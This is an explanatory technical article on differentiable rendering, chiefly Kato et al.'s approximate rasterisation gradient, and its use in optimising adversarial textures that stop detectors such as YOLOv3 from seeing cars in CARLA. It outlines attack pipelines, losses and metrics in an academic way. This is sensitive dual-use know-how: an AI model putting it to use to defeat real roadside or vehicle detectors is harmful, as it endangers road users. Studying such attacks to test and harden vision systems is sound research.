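# Differentiable rendering with approximate gradients for rasterisation, and its use in training adversarial textures on 3D models

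## What is an adversarial texture, and why does making one call for a differentiable renderer?

An adversarial texture is a pattern of colours on the surface of a 3D object that causes a computer vision model to make mistakes about that object. To find one, researchers use a program that starts from some colouring, often random noise, produces an image of the object, runs the vision model on that image, and adjusts the colours slightly to make the model's output worse. The program repeats this cycle many times. To choose each adjustment, it needs the derivatives of the model's output with respect to every colour on the object. Calculating these requires differentiating through the renderer, the software that turns the 3D object into a flat image.

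Most renderers only produce images. *OpenDR* (Loper and Black, 2014) defines a differentiable renderer as one that supplies both the pixels as a function of the scene's parameters and the derivatives of those pixels with respect to the same parameters.

Suppose a camera on a pole photographs a car parked at the side of a road. An object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in an image, should detect the car. An attacker can repaint the car but cannot alter the camera or the detector.

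### From a mesh to an image

In computer graphics, the car is a mesh, which consists of a list of points in space (vertices) and a list of triangles (faces), each of which refers to the three vertices at its corners. The car's paintwork is the texture, and each colour value stored in it is a texel. A UV map assigns every point on the car's surface a position on the flat texture image, so changing one texel repaints one known spot on the car. The camera parameters are the camera's position, direction and lens settings, such as the field of view.

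The renderer first projects the vertices, which means that it works out from the camera parameters where each corner of each triangle lands on the flat image. Then it rasterises: for each pixel it checks which triangle covers the pixel's centre, and if several do, it keeps the one nearest the camera. It looks up the texture at the matching point of that triangle, usually blending neighbouring texels, and finally it shades the result according to the light. Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, shade with a short formula. They multiply the surface colour by

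lᵃ + (nᵈ · n) lᵈ

where lᵃ is the strength of the light that comes from everywhere, lᵈ the strength of a lamp or sun in direction nᵈ, and n the direction that the surface faces. If both lights have strength 0.5 and the car door faces 60 degrees away from the sun, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A texel with a red value of 200 then gives a pixel with a red value of 150.

Projection, texture lookup and shading are differentiable, but rasterisation is a yes-or-no test of whether a triangle covers a pixel. If a vertex at the edge of the bonnet moves slightly, the pixel beside it keeps the colour of the road. If the vertex moves a little further, the pixel jumps to the colour of the bonnet. The derivative of the pixel with respect to the vertex is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives an optimiser no information about where to move the vertex. Kato and colleagues kept the ordinary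 image but replaced the zero derivative with an approximate gradient they designed.

Texture colours are easier to handle because their derivatives need no approximation. While the car and camera stay still, the door pixel equals 0.75 times its texel, so its derivative with respect to that texel is 0.75. But computing such derivatives for a whole image requires a record of which texel went into which pixel, and with what weight, and an ordinary renderer outputs only the image.

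### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's output is from what the person running the optimisation wants. Someone training a detector wants a high "car" score wherever there is a car, but an attacker wants a low one and can use the score itself as the loss to minimise. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each number the attacker controls, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the texture usually lowers the loss.

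Backpropagation is the method that computes all these entries in one backward pass, by the chain rule. For a texture T, an image I and a loss L,

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂T

Standard deep-learning software computes the first factor from the detector. The second has to come from the renderer, and without it the attacker can't compute the product, however well they know the detector.

Without derivatives, one could measure the effect of each colour value by changing it and rendering again, but every step would then need one rendering per value. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a car texture of 2048 by 2048 texels, which has about 12.6 million colour values, so a single step would take about 12.6 million renderings. The method in that paper instead searches for a small square block, enlarges each of its pixels, and repeats the block over the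 whole vehicle. A block of 16 by 16 pixels has only 768 colour values, but the roof and the door must then carry the same pattern. According to *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), attacks on 3D objects relied mainly on such searches, or on training a proxy network, until differentiable renderers arrived.

### Repainting an object instead of editing a photograph

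Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) date the discovery of adversarial examples to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. In the original setting, the attacker has one photograph x and a model f, and looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). The change can be too faint for a person to see. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a stop sign that a model classifies as a speed limit sign after the change is added.

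Such an attacker has to change the image after the camera has taken it, so securing the camera prevents the attack. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative in which the attacker may alter only the object. It writes the image as I = R(S; P, L), where R is the renderer, S the object, P the camera parameters and L the lighting. This attack is much harder because shape, texture and lighting jointly determine the pixels, so the attacker can't change each one independently. A texel on the car's door may fill several pixels when the camera is close, share one pixel with its neighbours when the camera is far away, and disappear from view when the car turns round. Its colour in the image also changes in rain or at dusk.

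A hidden texel also receives no gradient. In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) optimised a pattern on a sphere and found that only the part the camera could see changed much. Attackers who want a texture to work from all sides therefore minimise the average loss over many random viewpoints and lights, a procedure called expectation over transformation. They also don't try to keep the pattern faint because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a physical pattern has to be strong enough for a camera to register it.

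Adversarial patterns differ in how much of the object they cover. An adversarial patch is a flat image of limited size, such as a printed sheet on a car's door or a sticker on a road sign, and the camera cannot see it from many directions. A texture over the whole surface follows the object's curves, so part of it is visible from every viewpoint. *FCA* (2021), an attack on car detectors, uses a full-surface texture. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) list that texture as "Full UV" in *ALLUDE*, a system for testing such attacks. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* instead counts FCA among the methods that attach colours directly to the faces of the mesh, without a UV map. The "Full UV" label can therefore mislead, and "Full" probably refers to coverage.

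Attacks differ as well in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the researcher optimises the texture with the gradients of the very model that it is meant to defeat. In a transfer test the researcher takes the finished texture to a model that played no part in the optimisation. *RAUCA* (2024), another car attack, uses the detector YOLOv3 as its white-box model, in line with earlier work, and *FCA* includes transfer tests on YOLOv5 and other detectors. An attacker in the street would rarely have the roadside detector's internal weights, so transfer results say more about that situation. (The surveys are no help with vocabulary here: Guesmi and colleagues file transfer under "grey-box" attacks, while Wei and colleagues reserve that word for an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its parameters.)

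### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score an attack

YOLOv3 divides the image into a grid and proposes several boxes for each grid cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score for whether it contains any object, and a probability for each class, such as car, person or bench. The software discards most proposals because their scores are low. To hide the car from the detector, the attacker has to suppress every box that would otherwise survive, so the loss that Xiao and colleagues use against YOLOv3 penalises the largest score for the target class over all cells and boxes.

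To score the attack, we need a rule for when a detected box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the detected box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. A detected box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 square pixels with it out of a combined 6,000, giving an IoU of 0.67. If the detected box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 3,000 out of 7,000, giving an IoU of 0.43. With the customary threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as a detection of the car.

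In a set of 100 photographs that each contain the car, the detector might find the car in 90 when it has plain paint. With the adversarial texture, the detector might find it in 27, all of them among the original 90.

*FCA* defines P@0.5 as the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and here it falls from 90 to 27. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of previously detected cars that the detector now misses or mislabels, which is 63 out of 90, or 70 percent. Some papers instead count all frames without a detection, which gives 73 percent here because it includes ten cars that the detector missed even without the attack. In *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues object to ASR for this reason. The detector missed the object without any attack in 14 of the 100 test configurations they sampled.

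They prefer mAP@50, mean average precision at the same threshold. To compute it, one sorts all the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recording at each point the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of all true cars found so far). Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes, so the two are equal when cars are the only class. In the example, mAP@50 drops from 0.90 to 0.27 if the detector raises no false alarms. If it also produced 27 wrong boxes with higher confidence than any right one, the 0.27 would roughly halve, but P@0.5 as counted above and ASR would not change. A lower mAP@50 under attack means a stronger attack, but the value is only informative when compared with that for the unpainted car.

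### CARLA

Most research groups can't repaint a real car for each trial and photograph it from thousands of positions, in rain and at dusk. Many use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) created for developing and testing self-driving systems. It is built on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. A server runs and renders the simulated town, while a Python client program places the cars and cameras, sets the weather and receives the images. The first version had two towns, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of light and weather. CARLA also provides the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, so researchers don't have to label the images themselves to calculate IoU.

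This is close to ideal for the roadside example, except that the images come without gradients. In *UNDREAM*, Phute and colleagues list seven simulators and datasets that run on Unreal Engine, including CARLA, and none is differentiable. Differentiable renderers such as PyTorch3D and Mitsuba return gradients but offer no traffic or complex weather. Most researchers have therefore optimised their textures in one program and tested them in another. Lighting and material reflections differ between the two, so a pattern that defeats the detector in the first may fail in the second.

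Newer versions of CARLA have not changed this. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a much more realistic engine, but that version limited the weather to daylight and left out most of the older towns. The version on Unreal Engine 4.26 continued alongside it, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) described an upgrade that was still the newest entry in CARLA's list of releases in April 2026.

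### From OpenDR to game engines

Loper and Black believed that their OpenDR system (2014) was the first generally available differentiable renderer. It returned derivatives for vertices, camera and surface brightness, so it could fit a body shape to an image. It could not have optimised a texture map, because Loper and Black left derivatives for texture map values to future work. Kato and colleagues' 2017 renderer passed gradients to texture as well as to lighting, camera and shape.

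Within a year, in October 2018, Xiao and colleagues used a reimplementation of that renderer to attack classifiers and YOLOv3, altering the shapes and colours of meshes until the models failed on them. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through differentiable renderers, dates the adversarial use of differentiable rendering to 2019, when Xiao's paper and two others, by Liu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, appeared at conferences.

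Earlier attacks on cars used other methods. *CAMOU* (2018) trained a network to imitate the engine's rendering, and the mosaic pattern of 2020 was found by search. In 2021, *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* and then *FCA* used a renderer like Kato and colleagues' to make car textures, which were tested in CARLA. *RAUCA* added weather to the optimisation in 2024.

The most recent work couples the two kinds of program. *UNDREAM* linked Unreal Engine to Mitsuba in October 2025. *Tex3D* (2026) runs the robot simulator MuJoCo in step with the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast to train textures on objects a robot handles. *ALLUDE*, from July 2026, extends the Unreal–Mitsuba pairing to Linux servers. Phute and colleagues used it to retest CAMOU, *FCA* and *RAUCA* in changing weather and from moving cameras, and found that all three were less effective.

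## How does Kato et al.'s renderer pass gradients through rasterisation?

Kato et al. replace the zero derivative of rasterisation with the change in a pixel's colour divided by the distance a vertex would have to move to cause that change. In the doctoral thesis *Learning 3D mesh reconstruction from 2D images*, Kato (2020) calls the result an "inaccurate but useful pseudo gradient".

### Why the true derivative is zero

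One triangle and one grey pixel are enough to show the problem. The triangle has a flat colour of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the background has a colour of 0.2. The triangle's base runs from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and its apex is at (3, 10). The pixel's centre is at (6, 5), two units to the right of the triangle's edge, so the pixel shows the background.

Suppose that only the apex moves, and only horizontally. As it moves right, the edge tilts, and halfway up the triangle the edge moves half as far as the apex does. The pixel stays at 0.2 until the apex reaches x = 7. The edge then meets the pixel's centre, and the pixel jumps to 0.8. It keeps that colour until the apex reaches x = 12, when the triangle's left edge passes over the centre and the pixel returns to 0.2.

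The derivative of the pixel's colour with respect to the apex's position is therefore zero everywhere except at 7 and 12, where it doesn't exist. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a white triangle between two black ones. A pixel on the white triangle blends the colours of its three white corners. The blend is white wherever the corners are, so its derivatives with respect to their positions are all zero.

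If a triangle has a pattern on it, the pattern slides under the pixel as a vertex moves, so the pixel's colour changes smoothly and has a derivative. But this derivative only covers pixels already inside the triangle, so it can't be used to tell which pixels the triangle is about to gain or lose. Kato and colleagues leave this sliding out of their derivation by assuming that a face's colour doesn't depend on where its vertices are.

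### A pixel outside the triangle

Kato and colleagues replace the sudden change in a pixel's colour with a gradual one. The vertex is currently at x₀, and an edge first meets the pixel's centre when the vertex reaches x₁. Moving the vertex by δx = x₁ − x₀ changes the pixel's colour by δI = I(x₁) − I(x₀), so if the colour changed evenly, its slope would be δI / δx. In the example, the apex has to move from 3 to 7 and the colour rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the slope is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. Here δx is the 4 units the vertex moves, not the 2-unit gap between the edge and the pixel.

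The ramp has a kink at the vertex's present position. To the right of x₀ its slope is 0.15, but to the left it is flat, because moving the apex away leaves the pixel on the background. Some rule has to choose between the two slopes, and Kato and colleagues base theirs on the error signal δP. This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel's colour, which backpropagation has already computed by the time it reaches the renderer. A negative δP means that a brighter pixel would lower the loss, and a positive δP means that a darker one would. The rule is

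∂I/∂x = δI / δx, if δP · δI < 0

∂I/∂x = 0, if δP · δI ≥ 0

So the gradient is nonzero only if moving the vertex to x₁ would change the pixel's colour in the direction that reduces the loss. If no horizontal position of the vertex would bring the triangle over the pixel, x₁ doesn't exist and the gradient is also zero.

Suppose the error signal is −0.5. The product −0.5 × 0.6 is negative, so the renderer uses the slope, and the chain rule gives the apex a gradient of −0.5 × 0.15 = −0.075. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which moves the apex to the right, towards the pixel. If the error signal is +0.5 instead, the pixel should be darker. Moving the triangle over it would brighten it, and moving the triangle away would change nothing, so the gradient is zero.

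The rule also works for a triangle on the other side of the pixel. If the apex had to move 4 units left, δx would be −4 and the slope −0.15. An error signal of −0.5 would then give a gradient of +0.075, and gradient descent would move the apex left. For a dark triangle on a bright background, δI is negative, so the gradient is nonzero only when the pixel should become darker.

### Why the rule depends on the loss

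In Kato et al.'s renderer, the derivative of a pixel's brightness with respect to a triangle's movement depends on the loss. The same triangle and pixel have a derivative of 0.15 per unit of movement under one loss and 0 under another. In ordinary backpropagation, the derivative would be 0.15 under both, because it depends only on the image, and the chain rule would then multiply it by the gradient of the loss. A fixed image function can't have two different derivatives at the same point, so the approximate gradient isn't the derivative of any image that the renderer could have drawn.

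The gradient that reaches the apex is 0.15 · min(δP, 0), which is not linear in the error signal δP, so it can matter whether a program adds losses before or after backpropagating. For example, one loss might send −0.5 to the pixel and another +0.5. If the program adds the losses first, the signals cancel and the apex receives no gradient. If it backpropagates each loss separately and then adds the results, the apex receives −0.075 + 0 = −0.075. With a true derivative, both procedures would give the same answer.

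The ramp is also recomputed from the vertex's current position. When the apex has moved from 3 to 5, only 2 units remain before it reaches 7, and the slope has doubled to 0.3. Integrating these slopes doesn't give the pixel's colour, because the total grows without limit as the apex approaches 7, whereas the real change is 0.6.

The argument for this approximation is that an optimiser needs a useful direction more than a correct derivative. The 2020 survey by Kato and colleagues illustrates this with the white triangle, where the vertex should move if the aim is to darken the pixel and stay where it is if the aim is to brighten it. A gradient computed without regard to the aim is the same in both cases, a weakness the survey attributes to OpenDR, the earlier general-purpose renderer. Because Kato et al.'s method uses the loss gradient at each pixel to distinguish the cases, it only works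 where that gradient is available, as it is in neural network training but not in every use of a renderer.

### A pixel inside the triangle

If the triangle already covers the pixel, the vertex can uncover it by moving either way. Kato and colleagues compute one slope for the exit on the left (a) and one for the exit on the right (b), apply the sign rule to each of them, and add the two:

∂I/∂x = δIᵃ / δxᵃ + δIᵇ / δxᵇ

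When the apex of the example is at x = 9, the pixel has the triangle's colour, 0.8. Moving the apex 2 units left to x = 7, or 3 units right to x = 12, uncovers the background and changes the colour by −0.6. The left slope is −0.6 / −2 = 0.3 and the right slope is −0.6 / 3 = −0.2, so their sum is 0.1.

With an error signal of +0.5, the pixel should become darker. Either exit would darken it, so both slopes contribute to the gradient, which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Because the gradient is positive, gradient descent moves the apex left, towards the nearer exit. With an error signal of −0.5, both terms are zero, because uncovering the background can't make the pixel brighter.

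The sum can be zero even when moving the apex in either direction would help. If the apex is at 9.5, both exits are 2.5 units away, and the slopes, 0.24 and −0.24, cancel. In a real image, gradients from other pixels usually make the total nonzero.

Equation 4 in the paper, which covers the right-hand exit, contains a misprint. The condition for a non-zero slope correctly uses δIᵇ, but the condition for a zero slope uses δIᵃ, the colour change at the other exit. The version published at CVPR in 2018 and Kato's thesis have the same misprint. The misprint makes no difference when both exits reveal the same colour, as in the example. Inside a mesh, however, a light triangle may take over the pixel on one side and a dark one on the other, and the printed equation then gives either two answers or none. The last line should almost certainly have δIᵇ in place of δIᵃ, which would restore the symmetry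 with equation 3.

### From one triangle to a whole mesh

The vertical direction works the same way, with x and y exchanged. By the chain rule, a vertex's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all pixels. This gradient then passes back through the projection to the vertex's 3D position.

Kato and colleagues add a check to the backward pass for overlapping triangles. If another surface that doesn't contain the vertex hides the point where the moving edge would meet the pixel, no gradient flows. Suppose a lamp post stands between the camera and the car. Stretching the bonnet until it reached a pixel on the post would not change that pixel, because the post would still be in front. Without the check, the bonnet's vertices would still receive a gradient from that pixel.

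The renderer uses the ramp only in the backward pass. If it also used the ramp to draw the image, the pixel in the first example would have a colour of 0.5 when the apex was halfway, at x = 5, although no triangle covered it. Colours would leak out of the faces and the edges of objects would look blurred. Kato and colleagues therefore draw the image with the hard step, so it is the same as an ordinary rasteriser's. This helps an attacker because the detector receives images of a car with sharp outlines during the optimisation.

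Machine learning often combines an exact forward step with a different function's gradient on the backward pass, a method known as a straight-through estimator. The usual kind uses one fixed substitute for the gradient, whereas Kato et al.'s substitute changes with the error signal. In either case, the optimiser follows a gradient that may not match how the loss actually changes. In the first example, the apex moves a little at each step, but the image and the loss at that pixel stay the same until the apex reaches 7. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *Soft Rasterizer* that this mismatch between the image and its gradient can lead to uncontrolled behaviour during optimisation, and they blur the image itself instead.

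### Texture and light

In the 2017 renderer each face of the mesh has its own small texture, stored as a cube of s × s × s texels. To find the colour at a point on the face, the renderer writes the point as a weighted average of the three corners,

p = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

and uses the weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) as coordinates in the cube. The first corner of the triangle has the coordinates (1, 0, 0), the middle of the side between the first two corners has (½, ½, 0), and the centre of the triangle has (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The renderer then blends the texels around that position, a step that the paper calls bilinear interpolation.

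This layout needs no UV map, because the position on the triangle gives the position in the texture. It wastes texels, however, because the three weights always add up to 1, so the sampled points lie on a flat triangular slice through the cube. Kato and colleagues used s = 4 in their experiments, which gives 64 texels per face, and those in the corner opposite the slice never contribute to the image. The fineness of the pattern also depends on the mesh. A large door panel made of two triangles has only two cubes, while a headlamp made of two hundred triangles has two hundred.

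The light model is the short formula from the previous section, and its derivatives let an optimiser adjust the lights as well. In the car door example, the pixel's red value rises by 200 for each unit of ambient light lᵃ and by 100 for each unit of directional light lᵈ. The paper describes this as lighting "without shading", but the thesis corrects the phrase to "without shadows". A face darkens as it turns away from the lamp, but the object casts no shadows on itself or on the ground.

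The renderer does not model reflections either, and its shading and lighting are too simple to reproduce glossy car paint under a cloudy sky. Kato lists the simple shading and the limited choice of lights among the renderer's drawbacks, and also that the original code works only with Chainer, a deep-learning library.

### Reconstructing shapes from single photographs

Kato and colleagues first tested the gradient on reconstructing an object's 3D shape from a single image, a task unrelated to adversarial attacks. A neural network takes a 64 × 64 pixel image of the object and predicts how far to move each of a sphere's 642 vertices along each axis, so it outputs 642 × 3 = 1,926 numbers. Training uses no 3D models of the objects. The renderer draws the predicted shape's silhouette from known viewpoints, and the loss is the negative intersection over union of the drawn and true silhouettes.

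For some runs, Kato et al. added a small penalty on sharp folds, Σ(cos θ + 1)², where θ is the angle between two neighbouring faces. The penalty is zero when the faces form a flat surface, at 180 degrees.

The objects came from 13 categories of ShapeNetCore, a collection of 3D models, and the researchers rendered each object from 24 directions. They compared their network with one by Yan and colleagues that learns from silhouettes in the same way but builds shapes from voxels, the small cubes of a 3D grid. They again scored the results by intersection over union, this time of volumes, after converting the predicted and true shapes to grids of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels.

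The mesh network scored 0.602 on average and the voxel network 0.574. A third method, which looks up the most similar training picture and returns the true shape for that picture, scored 0.477. The mesh network beat the voxel network in 10 of the 13 categories, by most for loudspeakers (0.654 against 0.587) and aeroplanes (0.617 against 0.556). It did slightly worse on lamps, tables and cars (0.710 against 0.712 for cars). Kato and colleagues attribute these lower scores to shapes that are hard to make by deforming a sphere, which can't gain holes when its vertices move.

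These silhouettes had no texture or lighting, so the network learned from them where to put the vertices entirely through the approximate gradient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gradient can train a network, but weaker evidence of how good the gradient is, because the two networks differed in more than their renderers. One produced meshes and the other voxels, the pictures came from slightly different rendering settings, and the true silhouettes came from meshes in one case and from voxelised models in the other. Liu and colleagues later replaced only the renderer, by their account, and reached 0.623 from silhouettes, so the 2017 gradient had limited the network's accuracy.

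Rezende and colleagues had earlier treated a standard renderer as a black box and estimated gradients by random trials. Kato and colleagues write that their own gradients are "presumably more accurate", but they report no experiment that tests this.

### Style transfer and DeepDream

The other two experiments are much closer to making an adversarial texture. In both, the researchers optimise a mesh and its texels directly, using a loss from a trained image classifier with fixed weights.

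Style transfer gives an object the look of a painting. Kato and colleagues rendered a mesh, such as a rabbit or a teapot, from random directions with a randomly placed light, and passed the images through the classifier VGG-16. The style loss compares statistics of the network's internal activations for the rendered object with those for the painting. A second term penalises the squared distance each vertex moves from its original position, to keep the shape recognisable. A third penalises colour differences between neighbouring pixels, to suppress noise. They rendered at 448 by 448 pixels and shrank the images to 224 by 224 to smooth jagged edges. Each run took 5,000 updates with four images per update.

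The outlines of the rabbit and the teapot's lid took on straight edges from paintings by Douglas Coupland and Juan Gris, and the teapot's side took on the waves of Munch's *The Scream*. The tower in Bruegel's *The Tower of Babel* appeared on the rabbit's sides but not on its top.

DeepDream, originally a method for photographs, changes an image so that a chosen layer of a classifier responds more strongly. For the 3D version, Kato and colleagues rendered the models without lighting, maximised the response of a middle layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, and stopped after 1,000 updates. A nose and eyes appeared on the rabbit's face. The teapot's spout turned into a bird's head, and its body came to look like a bus.

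These experiments already use random viewpoints, so an attacker who replaced the style loss with a detector's "car" score would have most of what an adversarial texture requires. However, the experiments are a weak test of the approximate gradient. The only results are pictures, and the researchers tuned the weights of the three style-transfer terms by hand for each input. They also optimised vertices and texels together, with a step size 200 times as large for the texels, whose colours don't need the approximation. The rabbit's straightened outline must come from moved vertices, but colour changes alone could explain most of what the pictures show.

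### Where no gradient arrives

Each slope assumes that a single vertex moves either horizontally or vertically, so only some pixels can influence a triangle. Sliding one corner of the example triangle sideways by any distance keeps the triangle within the rows between y = 0 and y = 10, and sliding one up or down keeps it within the columns between x = 0 and x = 5. A pixel at x = 6 and y = 12 lies outside both ranges, so its gradient is zero, although moving the apex diagonally to x = 7 and y = 15 would cover it. Liu and colleagues show these regions of zero gradient in a diagram of the renderer's gradient flow, and the survey by Kato and colleagues also describes the renderer's reach by the object's extent in x and in y.

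Hidden faces are a more serious gap because they receive no gradient at all. Liu and colleagues showed the effect by fitting a model of the human body to a picture. The body completely hid the right hand in the starting pose, and optimisation with the 2017 renderer failed to bring the hand to the right place. They also tested the renderer by rotating a cube with coloured faces to match a target image, using 100 random pairs of starting position and target. The average final error was 93 degrees, or 81 degrees when the optimisation went from coarse to fine images, compared with 126 degrees for random guessing. A cube is a hard case because the face that should come into view is often on the far side at the start.

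Liu and colleagues add that the renderer can't optimise the depth of a triangle, because its gradients operate only in the plane of the image. With a perspective camera, however, moving a vertex away from the camera also shifts its position in the image, and that shift has a gradient. The order of surfaces has no gradient, so the optimiser gets no error signal that would lead it to bring a hidden triangle to the front.

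### The revised gradient

Dividing by δx is another weakness, because it makes the gradient very large when δx is small. If the apex in the first example is at x = 6.95, just short of the pixel, δx is 0.05, the slope is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, and an error signal of −0.5 gives a gradient of −6. With a step size of 1, the apex moves to 12.95, past the point where the triangle uncovers the pixel again. Kato reports that the method is unstable when δx is very small, and that it is slow because so many pixels contribute to each gradient.

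The thesis gives a second version that avoids the division. It considers three neighbouring pixels in a row, with colours p₋, p and p₊ from left to right and error signals g₋, g and g₊, where the middle pixel lies on the triangle. If the surface shifts slightly to the right, the middle pixel takes on some of its left neighbour's colour and passes some of its own to the right. The loss then falls at the rate

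−g (p₋ − p) − g₊ (p − p₊)

and for a shift to the left it falls at the rate

g (p − p₊) + g₋ (p₋ − p)

The renderer picks the direction in which the loss falls faster, or sets the gradient to zero if the loss would rise in both directions. It then divides the resulting gradient among the triangle's three vertices according to the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Suppose that the middle pixel and its left neighbour have the triangle's colour, 0.8, the right neighbour has the background's colour, 0.2, and only the right neighbour has an error signal, −0.5. Shifting the triangle to the right lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and shifting it to the left doesn't change the loss, so the triangle moves to the right. The rate stays at 0.3 however close the triangle's edge is to the pixel's centre.

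The revised gradient still depends on the loss, but it acts over a shorter distance than the original. In the first example, the pixel could affect an apex 4 units from the collision. With the revised gradient, a background pixel has to be next to the triangle to have any effect.

Kato compared the original and revised versions by deforming a sphere until its silhouettes matched those of a rabbit and a teapot from 24 directions. The test used no neural network or smoothness penalty, so it isolates the gradient much better than the 2017 reconstruction experiment. When the loss was the squared difference between pixels, the revised version ended with a lower error than the original, but the difference was too small to see in the finished shapes. It took 5 seconds for 100 steps, compared with 8 for the original. Smoothing the jagged edges by rendering larger images and shrinking them helped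 the original version most, probably because it prevented the vertices from making sudden large jumps.

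## Which parts of an attack on a 3D object use the approximate gradient?

An attack that only repaints an object does not use the approximate gradient, because the ramps of the 2017 renderer estimate how a pixel would change if a triangle moved, and a texture attack moves no triangles. Attacks that bend the object's surface depend partly on the approximate gradient, and attacks that turn the object or move the camera depend on it heavily.

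### The gradient of a texel

While the mesh, the camera and the lights stay fixed, rasterisation has the same outcome at every step of the optimisation. The same triangle covers the pixel, and the pixel's centre falls on the same spot of the texture. The pixel's colour is then

I = s (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the texels around that spot, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights with which the renderer blends them, and s is the shading factor. The derivative with respect to one texel is

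∂I/∂tₖ = s wₖ

The gradient with respect to the texture is the true derivative. For example, suppose a pixel on the car's door blends two texels with weights 0.75 and 0.25, the shading factor is 0.8, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel is 0.5. By the chain rule, the texels receive gradients of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the first texel is made 0.1 brighter and the car is rendered again, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.06 brighter, which matches the derivative exactly.

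A texel usually contributes to several pixels, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. If a neighbouring pixel takes half its colour from the first texel, with the same shading and an error signal of −0.2, it adds −0.08, and the texel's gradient falls from 0.30 to 0.22. For a whole image, the factors s w form a matrix A with one row for each pixel and one column for each texel. With the texture T and the background B written as lists of colours, and δ as the list of error signals, the image and the gradient are

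I = A T + B

∂L/∂T = Aᵀ δ

The image is linear in the texture. The texture gradient does not use the sign rule for moving triangles and is linear in the error signals, so a program gets the same gradient whether it adds several losses before or after backpropagating. A texel on the far side of the car has a column of zeros in the matrix A, so its gradient is zero. This is also correct, because repainting that texel would not change this image.

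The exact texture gradient has limits. The renderer that Xiao and colleagues used caps colours at 1, so the gradient is zero for any pixel that strong light has pushed past the cap. The detector is also far from linear, so even an exact gradient predicts only the effect of small steps. Finally, the gradient is exact only for the image that the differentiable renderer draws, and CARLA would draw the same car differently.

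### Does texture training need the approximation?

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write that the approximation lets gradients flow from the image back to the renderer's parameters. Their list of parameters includes texture images as well as vertices, camera and lights. For textures, this credits the approximation with something that the rest of the renderer does. (Their own experiments leave the textures unchanged, so the point does not affect their results.)

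Other renderers show that colour gradients can be computed without visibility gradients. The rasteriser in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, provides gradients for the attributes of visible surfaces, such as colour, but not for visibility, meaning which triangle appears at each pixel. In a blog post on rasterisation, Chan describes an even simpler approach that assumes the triangle behind each pixel never changes and lets PyTorch, a deep-learning library, differentiate the rest. That assumption is wrong at the edges of triangles when vertices move, but it holds in a texture attack because only the colours change. Liu and colleagues describe the defect of standard rasterisers as a failure to pass gradients from pixels to geometry, which does not include colour.

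The structure of the neural renderer's public code fits the derivation. The port in NVIDIA's Kaolin library (NVIDIA, 2019) first multiplies the texture by the ambient and directional light. It then moves the vertices into the camera's frame of reference, projects them onto the image, and passes the projected triangles and the lit texture to the rasteriser as separate inputs. It can also render the image at twice the required size and shrink it to smooth jagged edges, which changes only the weights in A if the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. The rasteriser is a separate function with its own backward pass, so the order of these steps supports the derivation but does not prove that the rasteriser computes s w correctly.

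An attacker who optimises only the colours could therefore remove the approximate gradient from the renderer and get the same texture, apart from rounding errors. This holds even when the program picks a random camera position for each step, as researchers do to make a texture work from many viewpoints, because the camera is fixed within each step. If such a texture fails in CARLA, errors in the approximate gradient cannot be the reason. The approximation would matter only if the attacker also optimised something like the car's parking position at the roadside.

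### Lights, vertices and cameras

Gradients for lights are also exact, because lights affect a pixel only through the shading factor, whose formula has ordinary derivatives. Xiao and colleagues use several directional lights, and a light behind a face adds nothing to that face's shading. This only introduces a kink in the formula where the face's normal (the direction it faces) is at right angles to the light.

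Moving a vertex can change a pixel in three ways. It can move the edge of a triangle over the pixel, which is the case the approximate gradient was made for. It can also tilt the triangle, which changes the shading smoothly and has a true derivative. In the car door example, where the panel faces 60 degrees away from the sun and the pixel has a red value of 150, tilting the panel 1 degree towards the sun raises the value to about 151.5. Finally, moving the vertex can shift the texture under the pixel.

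Kato and colleagues leave the dragged pattern out of their derivation, and the Python part of NVIDIA's port does not add it. The Python part computes no blending weights itself, so any gradient for the dragged pattern would have to come from the separate rasteriser function. PyTorch3D, a later differentiable renderer, returns gradients for the weights that locate a pixel within its triangle, which lets an optimiser account for the dragged pattern.

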